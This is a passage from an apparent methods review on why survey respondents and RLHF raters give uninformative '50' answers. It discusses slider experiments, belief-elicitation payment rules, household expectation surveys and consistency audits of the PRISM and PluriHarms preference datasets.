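| 90 | 15 | +3 | 18 |

The average answer falls from 38.5 to 36.2 percent. Deleting every 50 would have lowered it to 34.7, which is too low if 20 of the people who answered 50 meant it.

In this version, the analyst has to assume that the 30 people would otherwise have answered like everyone who didn't say 50. This is a strong assumption, because they may have said 50 because they knew less than the others. If they would have spread evenly over the other four answers, the average should have stayed at 38.5. The estimate of the surplus also comes from other people and perhaps other questions, and the size of the heap at 50 varies with who is asked and what they are asked.

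Even a good correction of this kind fixes only the overall distribution. The analyst still can't tell which 30 of the 50 people had no idea. This has little effect on estimates of how dangerous the public thinks a risk is, but it makes it much harder to find out whether the people who fear the risk most are the ones who take precautions.

### A heap that survives the scale

Mandel and Irwin gave all their participants a slider from 0 to 100, and nearly a quarter of one group still answered exactly 50. The participants, Americans and Canadians aged 18 to 60, read an invented intelligence report about 1,000 displaced civilians. An analyst judged it "likely" or "unlikely" that half the civilians would survive (or, in some versions, die). Participants then gave their best estimate of the probability the analyst had in mind.

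All the participants had first seen a table of the terms NATO uses for probability. In the full table, "likely" means 60 to 90 percent and "unlikely" means 10 to 40 percent. Neither range includes 50, so by NATO's definitions 50 was the wrong answer for everyone. Mandel and Irwin varied whether the analyst's forecast contained the term, its percentage range or both.

| What the forecast contained | Answered exactly 50 | Answered 49 to 51 | Best estimate inside NATO's range |
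|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 23.3% | 37.2% | 39.9% |
| Word and range | 5.5% | 9.0% | 69.0% |
| Range only | 2.6% | 5.8% | 69.2% |

When people were given only the word, the median estimate was about 50 for both "likely" and "unlikely". Adding the range made a large difference, but adding the word to the range made no meaningful difference. People also easily miss a target on a slider, as the column for 49 to 51 shows. More than a third of the word-only group's answers in that column were not exactly 50.

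The words produced a cluster of answers at about 50 and also pulled the other answers toward 50. After Mandel and Irwin removed everyone who answered from 49 to 51, the remaining word-only answers were on average 12 points from 50 in the right direction. With the range alone, the figure was about 17 points. An analyst who removed the cluster and trusted the rest would still underestimate how far apart the two words are meant to be.

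These results contradict Fischhoff and De Bruin's less directly than they seem to, because Fischhoff and De Bruin's respondents were judging risks, while Mandel and Irwin's were guessing what someone else meant by a word. Still, a visible scale isn't enough to prevent a heap of answers in the middle. If people have no number in mind and nothing on the page suggests one, many will put the slider there.

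Mandel and Irwin also asked for the lowest and highest probability the analyst might have had in mind. People who answered 50 gave narrower ranges than other people, averaging 27 points against 33, whereas one might expect wider ranges if 50 meant "I don't know". In the word-only group, a quarter of those who said 50 gave the same number for both, compared with 3.7 percent of everyone else.

About 11 percent of the word-only group, give or take a point, answered 50, 50 and 50, and almost nobody in the other groups did. Taken literally, these answers mean the person was certain that the analyst meant exactly 50 percent, which would be a strange reading of the word "likely". Mandel and Irwin suggest that these people find it hard to connect verbal probabilities with numbers at all. They may also have been using 50 to mean "no idea", or not trying very hard. Lack of effort remains possible even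 though they had to move the slider from 0 to the middle each time and the survey company had removed people who failed an attention check. A researcher who searched for uninformative 50s by looking for wide ranges would have missed these answers.

The usual link between low numeracy and answering 50 was absent. People who said 50 were about as numerate as the rest, even though more numerate participants generally kept closer to NATO's ranges. The people who said 50 were also older, averaging 47 years old compared with 43 for the rest. That doesn't conflict with the earlier finding about children, since nobody in this sample was under 18. The numeracy result is harder to reconcile with earlier findings, but low numeracy may lead to more 50s for some questions and not others.

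### Explaining the payment

A more direct test of whether people report what they believe is to tell them a probability and ask them to report it. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, did this with students in Pittsburgh, about 60 in each group. Participants saw a red urn and a blue urn and learned, for example, that the computer would pick the red one with a chance of 8 in 10. They then reported the chance that it had picked red. The right answer was 80 percent, and giving it required no other knowledge or calculation.

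Each report gave participants a chance of winning $8, set by the *binarized scoring rule*. This is the quadratic rule, but it gives chances of a prize instead of dollars to remove the effect of risk aversion. If the true chance is 80 percent, the possible reports have the following results.

| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
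| 70 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Every group read that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning. One group also saw the full numbers for the payment rule, including the two chances of winning attached to any guess they were considering. A second group had the same payment rule but saw no numbers. A third group saw the full numbers and had a calculator that combined the two chances into the overall chance of winning.

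When the right answer was 50, the groups hardly differed, with between 22 and 25 percent of reports wrong. The groups differed when the right answer was 20, 30, 70 or 80. The next table shows the share of reports that were wrong for those four probabilities.

| What participants knew about the payment | Wrong reports | Between the truth and 50 | Toward the nearer end | Past 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
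| No numbers | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| Full numbers | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% | 7.2% |
| Full numbers and calculator | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% | 6.5% |

(The third column includes reports of exactly 50.) Giving people full information about a payment that rewards the truth more than doubled the share of false reports and made nearly five times as many reports move toward the center. Confusion about the task can't explain this, because people who saw no numbers mostly repeated the probability correctly.

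Risk aversion doesn't explain the misreporting either, since Danz and colleagues measured each person's attitude to risk and it did not predict who misreported. Some participants seem to have wanted a decent chance of winning whichever urn came up. One wrote, "I kept my initial answers at 50 percent", because this gave a 75 percent chance of the prize anyway. Others apparently couldn't combine the two chances, since the calculator removed the tilt toward the center. Two in five reports were still wrong with the calculator, so arithmetic was only part of the problem. Mistakes also made little difference to the chance of winning the $8 prize, which fell by one percentage point when a report was off by 10 points.

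In another test, Danz and colleagues asked people to choose among pairs of chances like those in the table above, without mentioning beliefs. Most people did not pick the pair with the best overall chance, and their choices leaned toward the middle. The payment itself is evidently unattractive or confusing in a way its designers didn't foresee.

One group started without numbers and learned about the payment gradually, from feedback at the end of each round. For probabilities other than 50 percent, their wrong reports rose from 20 percent in the first two rounds to 41 percent in the last two. Reports that moved toward the center rose only from 3 to 9 percent, while those that moved toward the nearer end rose from 15 to 28 percent. These results support the claim that learning about the payment leads to false reports, but they give little support to the claim that false reports move toward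 the center. That claim rests mainly on the comparison between participants who were given full numbers and those who were given none.

In *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalyzed the data from the original experiments and confirmed the bias toward the center. This checks the original analysis but does not show that other participants would behave the same way.

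The bias can change what researchers conclude. Danz and colleagues repeated a 2007 experiment by Niederle and Vesterlund, in which men chose to compete in a tournament more often than women, partly because they were more overconfident about their rank. Men competed more in the new versions too. When participants saw no numbers for the payment, the gap in confidence also reappeared and helped explain the gap in competing. When they saw the numbers, the gap in confidence disappeared, so a researcher who ran only that version would have concluded that confidence played no part in the gap in competing.

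A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concludes that the most popular ways of paying for beliefs discourage truthful answers. Payment can still be used, because the group that saw no numbers had the same payment rule and gave the most accurate reports. It is sensible to tell people that honest answers earn the most and to show the formula only to those who ask. Only one of the 60 people in that group asked. This approach depends on participants trusting the experimenter, which may be easier to achieve in a university laboratory than in an online survey.

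### What a scale brings with it

These experiments show that researchers cause some of the excess 50s themselves, by asking an open question, presenting a forecast without numbers, or explaining the payment. "Fifty-fifty" explains the 50s from open questions well. It is less convincing for the Pittsburgh students, who had the right number on the screen and moved away from it because of the payment, so a remedy for one kind of 50 may not work for another.

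Showing people a scale is the easiest way to reduce uninformative 50 percent answers, but it can introduce other errors. If one of four runners must win a race, their chances should add up to 100 percent, so a person who gives each runner a 40 percent chance has made an error. In the eye-tracking study *Format dependent probabilities*, participants solved ten problems of this sort, and their answers broke the rule more often when they marked them on scales than when they came up with the numbers themselves. They also took longer and looked back at the problem more when they came up with their own numbers. An open question may lead people who have no idea to answer "fifty-fifty", while encouraging those who have some idea to think more carefully.

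*End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study of avalanche forecasts in Scotland, warns that a slider may make it hard to answer close to 1 percent, especially on a phone. The median answers in that study ranged from 5 percent at the lowest danger level to 90 percent at the highest, so the slider can't have distorted them much overall. But the difference between 1 and 5 percent matters for a rare disease, and researchers first noticed the heap of 50 percent answers in questions about rare events.

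*Examining the Link between the 'Middle Means Typical' Heuristic and Answer Behavior* (Stefkovics and Höhne, 2024) investigates whether respondents read the middle of a rating scale as the typical case. People who do, and who consider themselves typical, would choose the midpoint whatever the numbers around it mean. A slider's starting position might also matter. Mandel and Irwin started theirs at 0 and suspect that starting at 50 would have drawn answers further toward the middle, but they did not test this.

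The most serious drawback of a scale is that it can hide ignorance without removing it. A woman who knows nothing about a disease might write 50 in an empty box, and the number of 50s gives the analyst a rough idea of how many people are like her. If she sees a line instead, she might click at 35, which looks like a belief even though she still knows nothing about the disease. The slightly better results in the Dutch survey suggest that some people do find a more meaningful answer when they see the whole range, but they don't show how many. Researchers who use a scale therefore have at least as much reason as those who use an empty box to ask afterwards whether the number was a good estimate or the respondent didn't know.

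## Household surveys and the search for empty 50s

Economists who analyze household surveys usually work with interviews that others conducted years ago, so they can't add a visible scale or ask people what they meant. They have to infer from the numbers which 50s reflect a belief and which are empty. Their estimates of the share of 50s that are empty range from about 1 percent on one survey question to about 70 percent on another.

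The size of the heap also varies a great deal, as the table shows for some questions from the Health and Retirement Study of older Americans. Gouret collected the first four figures, and the other four come from Kleinjans and van Soest's *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions* (2010).

| Event | Year of survey | Answered 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Double-digit inflation within about ten years | 1998 | 32% |
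| A major depression within about ten years | 1998 | 26% |
| Blue-chip shares worth more in a year | 2006 | 23% |
| Living to 75 or more | 2006 | 22% |
| Health limiting one's work within ten years | 2002 | 32% |
| Working full-time past 62 | 2006 | 15% |
| Leaving an inheritance of $10,000 or more | 2006 | 7% |
| Receiving an inheritance within ten years | 2006 | 4% |

Answers of 50 percent are least common on questions where people have facts to go on. Someone with no living parents knows she is unlikely to inherit anything, while nobody can say much about inflation over the next ten years. This difference doesn't prove that the 50s about inflation are empty. Few people have an even chance of an inheritance, so that question would get few 50s even if everyone reported an honest belief.

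### Checking a 50 against the person's own range

Gouret looked for people who contradicted themselves in the Survey of Economic Expectations, a national telephone survey that asked respondents to imagine putting $1,000 into a diversified stock fund. Respondents first gave the lowest and highest amounts the investment might be worth in a year. The interviewer then asked for the percent chance that it would be worth more than each of four amounts, which were determined by the midpoint of the first two answers.

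Suppose a woman says the investment will be worth between $600 and $1,100. Her midpoint is $850, so the interviewer asks how likely it is to be worth more than $500, $900, $1,000 and $1,100. Because her lowest value was $600, she should be nearly certain that it will be worth more than $500. If she answers 50 percent, she isn't using the belief she just reported, and she may not have a belief about the investment's value at all.

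To measure the contradiction, Gouret predicts her answer from her range. People may use "lowest" and "highest" loosely, so he assumes only that she sees at most a 10 percent chance of ending at or below her lowest amount, and at most a 10 percent chance of ending at or above her highest. Her chance for "more than $500" should then be somewhere from 90 to 100 percent. He compares this with what she said:

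distance = | predicted chance − answer |

The distance is a range because the prediction is a range. For an answer of 50, the distance is 40 to 50 percentage points (0.40 to 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1). An answer counts as empty if the distance is at least 40 points, broadly informative if it is at most 10, and partly informative if it is in between.

| Her answer for "more than $500" | Distance in points | Classification |
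|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0 to 5 | Broadly informative |
| 80 | 10 to 20 | Broadly or partly informative |
| 70 | 20 to 30 | Partly informative |
| 60 | 30 to 40 | Partly informative or empty |
| 50 | 40 to 50 | Empty |
| 30 | 60 to 70 | Empty |

The choice of 10 percent matters much less than the cutoff for counting an answer as empty. If she might see up to a 20 percent chance of ending below her lowest amount, the distance for a 50 becomes 30 to 50 points, and the same answers count as empty as long as the cutoff also drops to 30. But someone who thought that a gap of 40 points could still leave some information in the answer would find no empty 50s.

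The method can't classify anyone whose first question is about an amount inside her own range. If the woman had said $700 and $1,100, her midpoint would be $900 and the first question would be about $800. Her range would then fit any answer from 0 to 100. This happened with 353 of the 1,231 people whose answers Gouret could examine, including 86 of the 236 who said 50.

The other 150 of those 236 answers, just under 64 percent, were empty. In a smaller sample of 979 people for whom he could estimate a full distribution of returns, the figure was 66 percent. Gouret summarizes this as at least 65 percent. He also concludes that 50s make up at most 70 percent of the answers he could identify as empty, though the share was about 62 percent in the larger sample and 74 percent in the smaller one.

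The test cannot show that a 50 is informative. It counts a 50 as empty if the first amount is outside the person's range and leaves it unclassified if the amount is inside. The share of 50s counted as empty therefore depends partly on how often the survey started with an amount outside the range. Comparing the two groups may be more useful. By Gouret's counts, 17 percent of people asked about an amount outside their range said 50, compared with 24 percent of those asked about an amount inside it. If the second group gave empty 50s as often as the first, nearly nine in ten of all the 50s would be empty. This is only a rough guess, since the groups may differ in other ways.

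There is also reason to think that 65 percent is too high. Most of the real cases are less clear than the $500 example. In the first of the survey's three waves, about three-quarters of the people with an empty first answer had $1,000 as their first amount, which means they had given a lowest amount of $1,000 or more. Someone who says she can't lose money and then gives a 50 percent chance of ending with more than $1,000 may mean that the investment is as likely to stay at $1,000 as to grow. Gouret's assumption allows at most a 10 percent chance of ending at or below the lowest amount, so it rules this out. For people whose lowest amount was exactly $1,000, it seems too strong.

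The test also leaves out many of the people who know least. Of the 1,651 people in the survey, 396 didn't give a lowest and a highest amount, and about 90 percent of those 396 said they didn't know.

Most of the empty answers other than 50 were multiples of ten or five. Some may have come from people who misheard the question. Someone who took "more than $500" to mean "less than $500" would say 5 instead of 95. Her answer would mislead an analyst, but it wouldn't show that she lacked a belief. Mishearing doesn't explain the 50s well, because someone who was nearly certain and got the question backwards would give a number near 0.

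#### What the empty answers do to an analysis

Gouret fitted a normal curve to each person's four answers, which gave him an expected return and a perceived risk (the curve's standard deviation) for everyone in the smaller sample. He then checked how well perceived risk predicted expected return in the first wave.

| People included | Variation in expected return that risk explains |
|---|---|
| Broadly informative first answers only | 82% |
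| Everyone he could classify, without the empty answers | Over 60% |
| Everyone he could classify, without the empty 50s | 43% |
| Everyone he could classify | 11% |
| Empty first answers only | 1% |

These figures suggest that removing only the empty 50s solves just part of the problem, but Gouret's sorting would produce much of this pattern anyway. Under a normal curve, someone who gives a 90 percent chance of ending above $1,000 must have an expected return of 1.28 times her risk, whatever that risk is, while someone who gives 50 percent must have an expected return of zero. Since $1,000 was the first amount for most of these people, selecting those with high first answers guarantees that expected returns will rise with risk, even if their beliefs are no better than anyone else's. The regressions are therefore weak evidence that the test found the right people, and the contradictions are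 better evidence.

### Rounding as a rival explanation

Kleinjans and van Soest attribute most of the 50s on some questions to rounding. They used answers from 14,584 people in seven waves of the Health and Retirement Study, from 1994 to 2006. In their model, a person gives no number, says 50 whatever her belief is, or reports her belief rounded to the nearest 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50.

Rounding to the nearest 50 should produce extra 0s and 100s as well as extra 50s. Suppose 100 people have beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 100, and all of them round this way. The 25 with beliefs below 25 say 0, the 25 with beliefs above 75 say 100, and the 50 in between say 50. When a question has many 50s but few 0s and 100s, something else must be producing the 50s, and Kleinjans and van Soest count the excess as empty.

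| Event | All 50s | Estimated empty 50s | Empty share of the 50s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health limiting one's work | 31.8% | 22.1% | 70% |
| Working full-time past 62 | 14.7% | 4.5% | 31% |
| Receiving an inheritance | 3.9% | 0.5% | 14% |
| Leaving $10,000 or more | 6.7% | 0.05% | 1% |

The second and third columns are shares of all respondents. Kleinjans and van Soest conclude that rounding can explain almost all of the 50s on three of the four questions. This is reasonable for the two questions about inheritances but too strong for the one about working past 62, where they estimate that nearly a third of the 50s are empty. In a simpler version of the model, which ignored differences in characteristics such as age and education, that share was about 42 percent.

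The estimates also depend on the assumption that beliefs follow a normal curve cut off at 0 and 100. On a question about receiving an inheritance, many people have good reason to say 0. If more people are certain than the curve allows for, the model will count some of their 0s as coarse rounding. It will then overestimate how common coarse rounding is and count empty 50s as rounded answers. Gouret's test avoids this problem because it assumes nothing about how beliefs are distributed.

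Even so, the model's estimates support the idea that some people say 50 in place of "don't know". Respondents who tended to give no number in some waves also tended to give empty 50s in others. The correlation between the two tendencies ranged from 0.48 for the question about health and work to 0.97 for the one about leaving an inheritance. On the health and work question, college graduates were about 8 percentage points less likely to give an empty 50 than otherwise similar people who had only finished high school.

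The later, published version, Kleinjans and van Soest's *Rounding, Focal Point Answers and Nonresponse to Subjective Probability Questions* (2014), concludes more cautiously that the empty 50s "matter for some of the probabilities". One difference is that Kleinjans and van Soest had added questions about the stock market and the chance of living to 75, which both have large heaps of answers at 50. They also conclude that allowing for rounding and empty answers has little effect on the estimated distribution of beliefs. That is reassuring for estimating what a population expects, but it doesn't help determine whether a particular person's 50 means anything.

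*Survey response in probabilistic questions and its impact on inference* applies a similar model to Dutch workers' expectations about their pensions and also finds substantial rounding but few empty answers.

#### Reading a 50 as an interval

In 2010, Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari proposed another approach that avoids deciding whether a 50 is empty. They treat each answer as an interval and infer its width from the same person's other answers on the topic. As Gouret describes the rule, a single answer such as 30 or 70 shows that the person rounds no more coarsely than to the nearest ten, so her 50 means somewhere from 45 to 55. An answer such as 35 shows that she rounds to the nearest five, which narrows her 50 to between 47.5 and 52.5.

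This requires few assumptions, but the resulting limits on the average belief can be too wide to be informative, as Kleinjans and van Soest note happened when Manski and Molinari applied minimal assumptions to people's chances of survival. The rule also assumes that someone who is exact about one thing is exact about related things. But a woman might have a good idea of her chance of losing her job, and answer 30, but have no idea whether her house will gain value.

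People can also answer more exactly on one part of the scale than on another. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, compared people's answers across all the probability questions in the Health and Retirement Study from 2002 to 2014. About half of the respondents gave more exact answers in the tails of the scale, below 25 or above 75, than in the center, while only about 5 percent did the opposite.

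A survey respondent might put her chance of moving to a nursing home at 3 percent and her chance of leaving an inheritance at 96 percent, but answer 50 for anything in between. If an analyst concluded from the 3 and the 96 that she rounds to the nearest percent, the analyst would take her 50 to mean exactly 50, when it could mean anything from 25 to 75. Giustinelli and colleagues therefore infer separate intervals for answers near the ends of the scale and answers near the middle, and they repeat this for each type of question: health, personal finances and the economy.

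A 50 that stands for 25 to 75 still shows that the person thinks the event is neither very likely nor very unlikely, which is much more useful to know about a rare disease than about the stock market. Kleinjans and van Soest count such an answer as rounding, even though it rules out only half of the scale. Part of the dispute over empty 50s is therefore about how vague an answer can be and still count as information.

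### Asking people what they meant

Some surveys have asked people what they meant by 50 percent. In 2008, the Health and Retirement Study put a follow-up question to people who gave a 50 percent chance that shares would be worth more in a year. It asked whether they meant that shares were about equally likely to rise or fall, or that they were unsure about the chances. By Gouret's count, 2,124 of the 3,399 people who said 50 (62 percent) were unsure. Hudomiet, Kézdi and Willis (2010) left those people out when they studied how that year's stock market crash affected expectations.

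The survey also accepted "don't know" as an answer, and 2,998 of the 15,727 respondents gave it. Together with the 2,124 people who said 50 and were unsure, they make up almost a third of the sample. Many people who don't know therefore still give a number, even when they can answer "don't know".

The American Life Panel, a survey run by the research organization RAND, used the same kind of follow-up over several years. *Heterogeneity in households' stock market beliefs* (von Gaudecker and Wogrolly, 2020) reports that 47 percent of the people who answered 50 were unsure. The panel also asked for the chances that the Dow Jones index would rise or fall by 20 percent or more. People who were unsure also answered 50 to these questions about half of the time.

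People who had said a rise and a fall were equally likely did the same about a third of the time. These answers make little sense. If there is a 50 percent chance that the Dow will fall and a 50 percent chance that it will rise by at least 20 percent, that leaves no chance of a 10 percent rise. Von Gaudecker and Wogrolly calculate that the Dow fell by 20 percent or more in only about 3 percent of the years from 1950 to 2016. Some people who chose "equally likely" probably had no real belief either, which would make 47 percent too low. But the figure could also be too high, since a person can be unsure about the chances and still have good reason to think they are close to even.

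#### Why people give round numbers

In a German survey, ignorance seems to play a much smaller part. The Bundesbank, which runs the survey, asked households to divide 100 percent among several ranges of future inflation. For *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys*, Dovern and Glas (2025) then had the survey ask anyone who had used a multiple of five what their main reason was. Of the 2,174 households that answered, 41 percent said the round numbers were their actual expectations, 24 percent said they wanted to simplify their answer and just 14 percent said they were uncertain about it.

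This conflicts with the American follow-ups less than it seems to. The 14 percent refers to people who used any multiple of five, such as 5 or 20, which nearly everyone did. The share was slightly higher, at 16 percent, among those who put 100 percent on one range or 50 percent on each of two. Households could also choose only one reason. Another 16.5 percent said they were unfamiliar with inflation or probability, wanted to save time, or would rather not have answered, any of which could lead to an empty answer.

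People may not know why they round, either. Dovern and Glas measured each household's uncertainty by how widely it had spread its percentages over the ranges. Households that said they rounded because they were uncertain were no more uncertain by this measure than the rest. Most households changed their inflation forecast from one month to the next, but about 90 percent kept the same share of multiples of five. For many people, rounding is probably a habit that has little to do with the question. A round number is therefore poor evidence of ignorance, and any claim that 50 is uninformative has to rest on studies of 50 itself.

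#### A question for every answer

Gouret objects that a follow-up only for people who say 50 will miss empty answers at other numbers. In *Do People Have Economic Expectations?*, Andre, Chopra and colleagues (2026) developed a question that can follow any answer. They ask whether the person already had an expectation, even a rough one, before the survey. Of 3,017 American households, 60 percent said they had one about inflation. Between 41 and 45 percent said they had one about stock returns, house prices, or the interest rates on savings accounts or credit cards.

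People without an earlier expectation were easier to influence. In a UK experiment, the instructions for a question about stock returns mentioned in passing a return of either 2 percent or 20 percent. Seeing 20 percent instead of 2 percent raised the average forecast by 4.9 percentage points among people who had no earlier expectation and by 2.6 points among the others. In another experiment, forecasts that people had only just formed were a weaker guide to how much they would invest.

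An answer that someone works out on the spot can still be informative. A woman who has never thought about house prices may know that several houses on her street are unsold, and give a sensible forecast when asked. Analysts can use the question to identify which answers to treat with caution, but deleting all of those answers would be a mistake.

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement disappears when the questions are about the same topic. For the stock market, the estimated share of empty 50s is about 65 percent with Gouret's test and 62 and 47 percent with the two follow-up questions. The very low estimates come from questions about inheritances, which people know far more about. Kleinjans and van Soest got results from 1 to 70 percent using the same survey and model, so most of that range must come from what the survey asked.

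The close match between 65 and 62 percent may be partly luck. Gouret's respondents were interviewed between 1999 and 2001, while the people in the follow-up were all over 50 years old and answered between February 2008 and February 2009, before, during and after a crash. The questions also differed. The Health and Retirement Study asked whether shares would rise, which a thoughtful person could well answer with 50. Gouret classified 50s as empty only when the question was about an amount outside the person's own range, and a thoughtful person would hardly ever give that answer there.

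Assumptions matter most when researchers interpret a single answer. Suppose the woman who gave a range of $600 to $1,100 says 50 percent for "more than $500" and then 30 percent for "more than $900". Under Manski and Molinari's rule, the 30 shows that she rounds to tens, so her 50 means 45 to 55. By Gouret's test, the same 50 is empty. His reading is more convincing here because it uses what she said about the investment, while the interval rule uses only how round her numbers are. But his test requires asking for a range first, which most surveys don't do.

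A researcher could compare two of the methods directly using data from the Health and Retirement Study. The later version of the rounding model covers the stock market question from 2002 to 2010, so its estimate for 2008 could be compared with what the same people said in the follow-up. If the two did not match on who had given an empty 50, that would show that the methods differ and not only the questions.

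For new surveys, Gouret suggests asking people for the lowest and highest amounts, then always starting with an amount below the lowest so that every first answer can be checked. This works for quantities such as returns or income. For events that either happen or don't, which have no lowest or highest amount, he recommends letting people give a range of probabilities, such as 20 to 70 percent, so that those with little idea of the chances don't have to choose a single number.

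## Audits of human preference data

An economist who doubts a 50 in a household survey can sometimes ask the respondent what she meant. Researchers who study preference data, the judgments that developers use to train language models, often can't even check whether a rater agrees with herself. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out, the available datasets don't reliably identify who gave which judgment. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on such data.)

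Two public datasets do identify their raters. The first is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024), for which 1,500 people from 75 countries chatted with language models. Participants wrote their own opening prompt, saw up to four responses from different models, and rated each response on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two responses to each new message.

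The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which asked 100 people in the United States to imagine an AI assistant answering each of 150 prompts helpfully and to rate the potential harm from 0 to 100.

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) used both datasets to ask whether such ratings express opinions at all. They borrowed the political scientist Philip Converse's idea of a *non-attitude*, an answer given without any underlying opinion. In 1964 Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related.

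### Raters who disagree with themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more.

| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 | 19.9% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 | 35.7% |

They then examined 44 of the PRISM pairs in which the prompt, response and model were identical, and sorted them by the likely reason for the gap. They define a constructed preference as a judgment that someone forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant.

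| Likely reason | Cases | Average gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 | A greeting, rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | 31.0 | A response that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | Agreement with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 |

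The 25 non-attitudes make up 57 percent of the 44 cases in the table, but this is not their share in PRISM as a whole, because the table includes only cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points. It leaves out people who rated the same greeting 80 both times. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

The labels also depend on the researchers' judgment about what people can have opinions on. The researchers labeled all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes because they could think of no preference that would explain the scores. They treat this pattern as support for their categories, but it follows largely from how they assigned the labels. A rater might also have had a reason the researchers didn't consider, such as finding a bland greeting fine on its own but poor beside three livelier ones.

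The larger counts have a more serious problem, because many of the "inconsistent" raters were judging different responses. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs involved identical responses. In 70 of the others, the prompt was the same but the responses differed, so different scores don't show that the rater was inconsistent.

The 19.9 percent also doesn't fit the other PRISM figures. The average gap across the 683 pairs was 23.7 points. If only 136 pairs differed by 15 points or more, those 136 would have to differ by about 60 points on average, while the 44 identical items differed by only 35. A robustness check applied the same similarity threshold to a much larger pool and found gaps of at least 15 points in 24,138 of 43,933 pairs, or 55 percent. That pool may consist mostly of different responses to the same prompt. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often people contradict themselves.

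The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, each pair rated by up to 100 people. In four of the pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other, so raters should have scored the two differently. In one such pair, one prompt asked how a school records and shares grades, and the other asked what personal details the school keeps on its pupils. The headline count of 240 includes 106 observations in which the rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as expected.

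The three remaining pairs are a better test because they made the same request in different words. In 71 percent of 281 observations, the two scores differed by 15 points or less, and in 17 percent they differed by more than 30. One person gave a score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But the average scores for those two prompts were 80 and 65, so raters as a group found one wording more alarming. This framing effect can occur even when every rater has an opinion. For two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5 percent of raters gave scores that differed by more than 30 points.

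After allowing for the expected differences, Ghafouri and colleagues classed 78 of the 673 observations (11.6 percent) as strongly inconsistent. This figure is a fairer summary than 35.7 percent, though it still depends on seven pairs and on one researcher's view of which prompts are equivalent.

### Do inconsistent raters drift toward the middle?

Ghafouri and colleagues also measured how much each PluriHarms rater's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

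inconsistency ratio = variance of her scores within the theme / variance expected for the same number of her scores picked at random

Most raters had ratios below 1, meaning they rated prompts within a theme more alike than prompts in general. Raters with ratios below the median gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average than those of the other raters. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to judge more permissively, so their inconsistency doesn't simply average out.

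A pull toward the middle could in principle produce the same difference, though nobody seems to have tested this inference. Uninformative 50s are a more plausible cause than compression alone, which would leave the ratio unchanged. For example, if a rater moves every score halfway toward 50, both variances fall to a quarter of their size. But a rater who answers 50 to random prompts in every theme blurs the differences between themes, which moves her ratio toward 1, and she also moves her average toward 50.

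Uninformative 50s probably can't explain the whole gap. The 14 prompts in the seven pairs had an average rating of about 55. If that held for all 150 prompts, the more consistent half of the raters would average about 62 and the less consistent half about 49. Replacing answers with 50 could not bring an average of 62 down to 49, and bringing it to 50 would mean replacing nearly all of them. This calculation is rough because the 14 prompts may not be typical. But raters also used the ends of the scale when a case was clear. On six extra prompts that Li and colleagues included as a check, the harmful ones averaged 92 and the harmless ones 7.

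Harmless prompts would provide a simple test. Inconsistent raters should rate them as more harmful than other people do if they are drifting toward the middle of the scale, but not if they are just more permissive.

Part of the difference may come from the ratio itself. PluriHarms contains prompts with different levels of harm by design, so a careful rater's scores should vary within a theme. The table shows three invented raters scoring the same five prompts.

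| Rater | Scores | Variance within the theme | Expected variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds everything in the theme harmful | 90, 90, 95, 95, 100 | 14 | 900 | 0.02 |
| Distinguishes mild from serious prompts | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 800 | 900 | 0.89 |
| Picks numbers near 50 for every prompt | 45, 48, 50, 52, 55 | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |

The careful rater looks almost as inconsistent as the one who isn't judging the prompts. The strict rater has the lowest ratio and the highest average, so strict raters alone could create a link between consistency and high harm ratings.

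The study's best-known result is that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. To test this, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt in a simulation and checked whether most of them considered it harmful, with 50 as the cutoff. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Seventeen of 150 prompts is 11.3 percent, and they don't explain how they got 18.6.

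Many of these verdicts were also easy to flip. Li and colleagues wanted borderline cases, so they aimed to take 64 percent of their prompts from the three middle levels of an 11-level harm scale. Removing half of the raters at random would also flip some verdicts, but the simulation doesn't include that comparison. An uninformative 50 is a particular problem here because it falls on the cutoff, so the analyst's rule for scores at the cutoff counts it as a vote for one side.

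### A spike at 50 in PRISM

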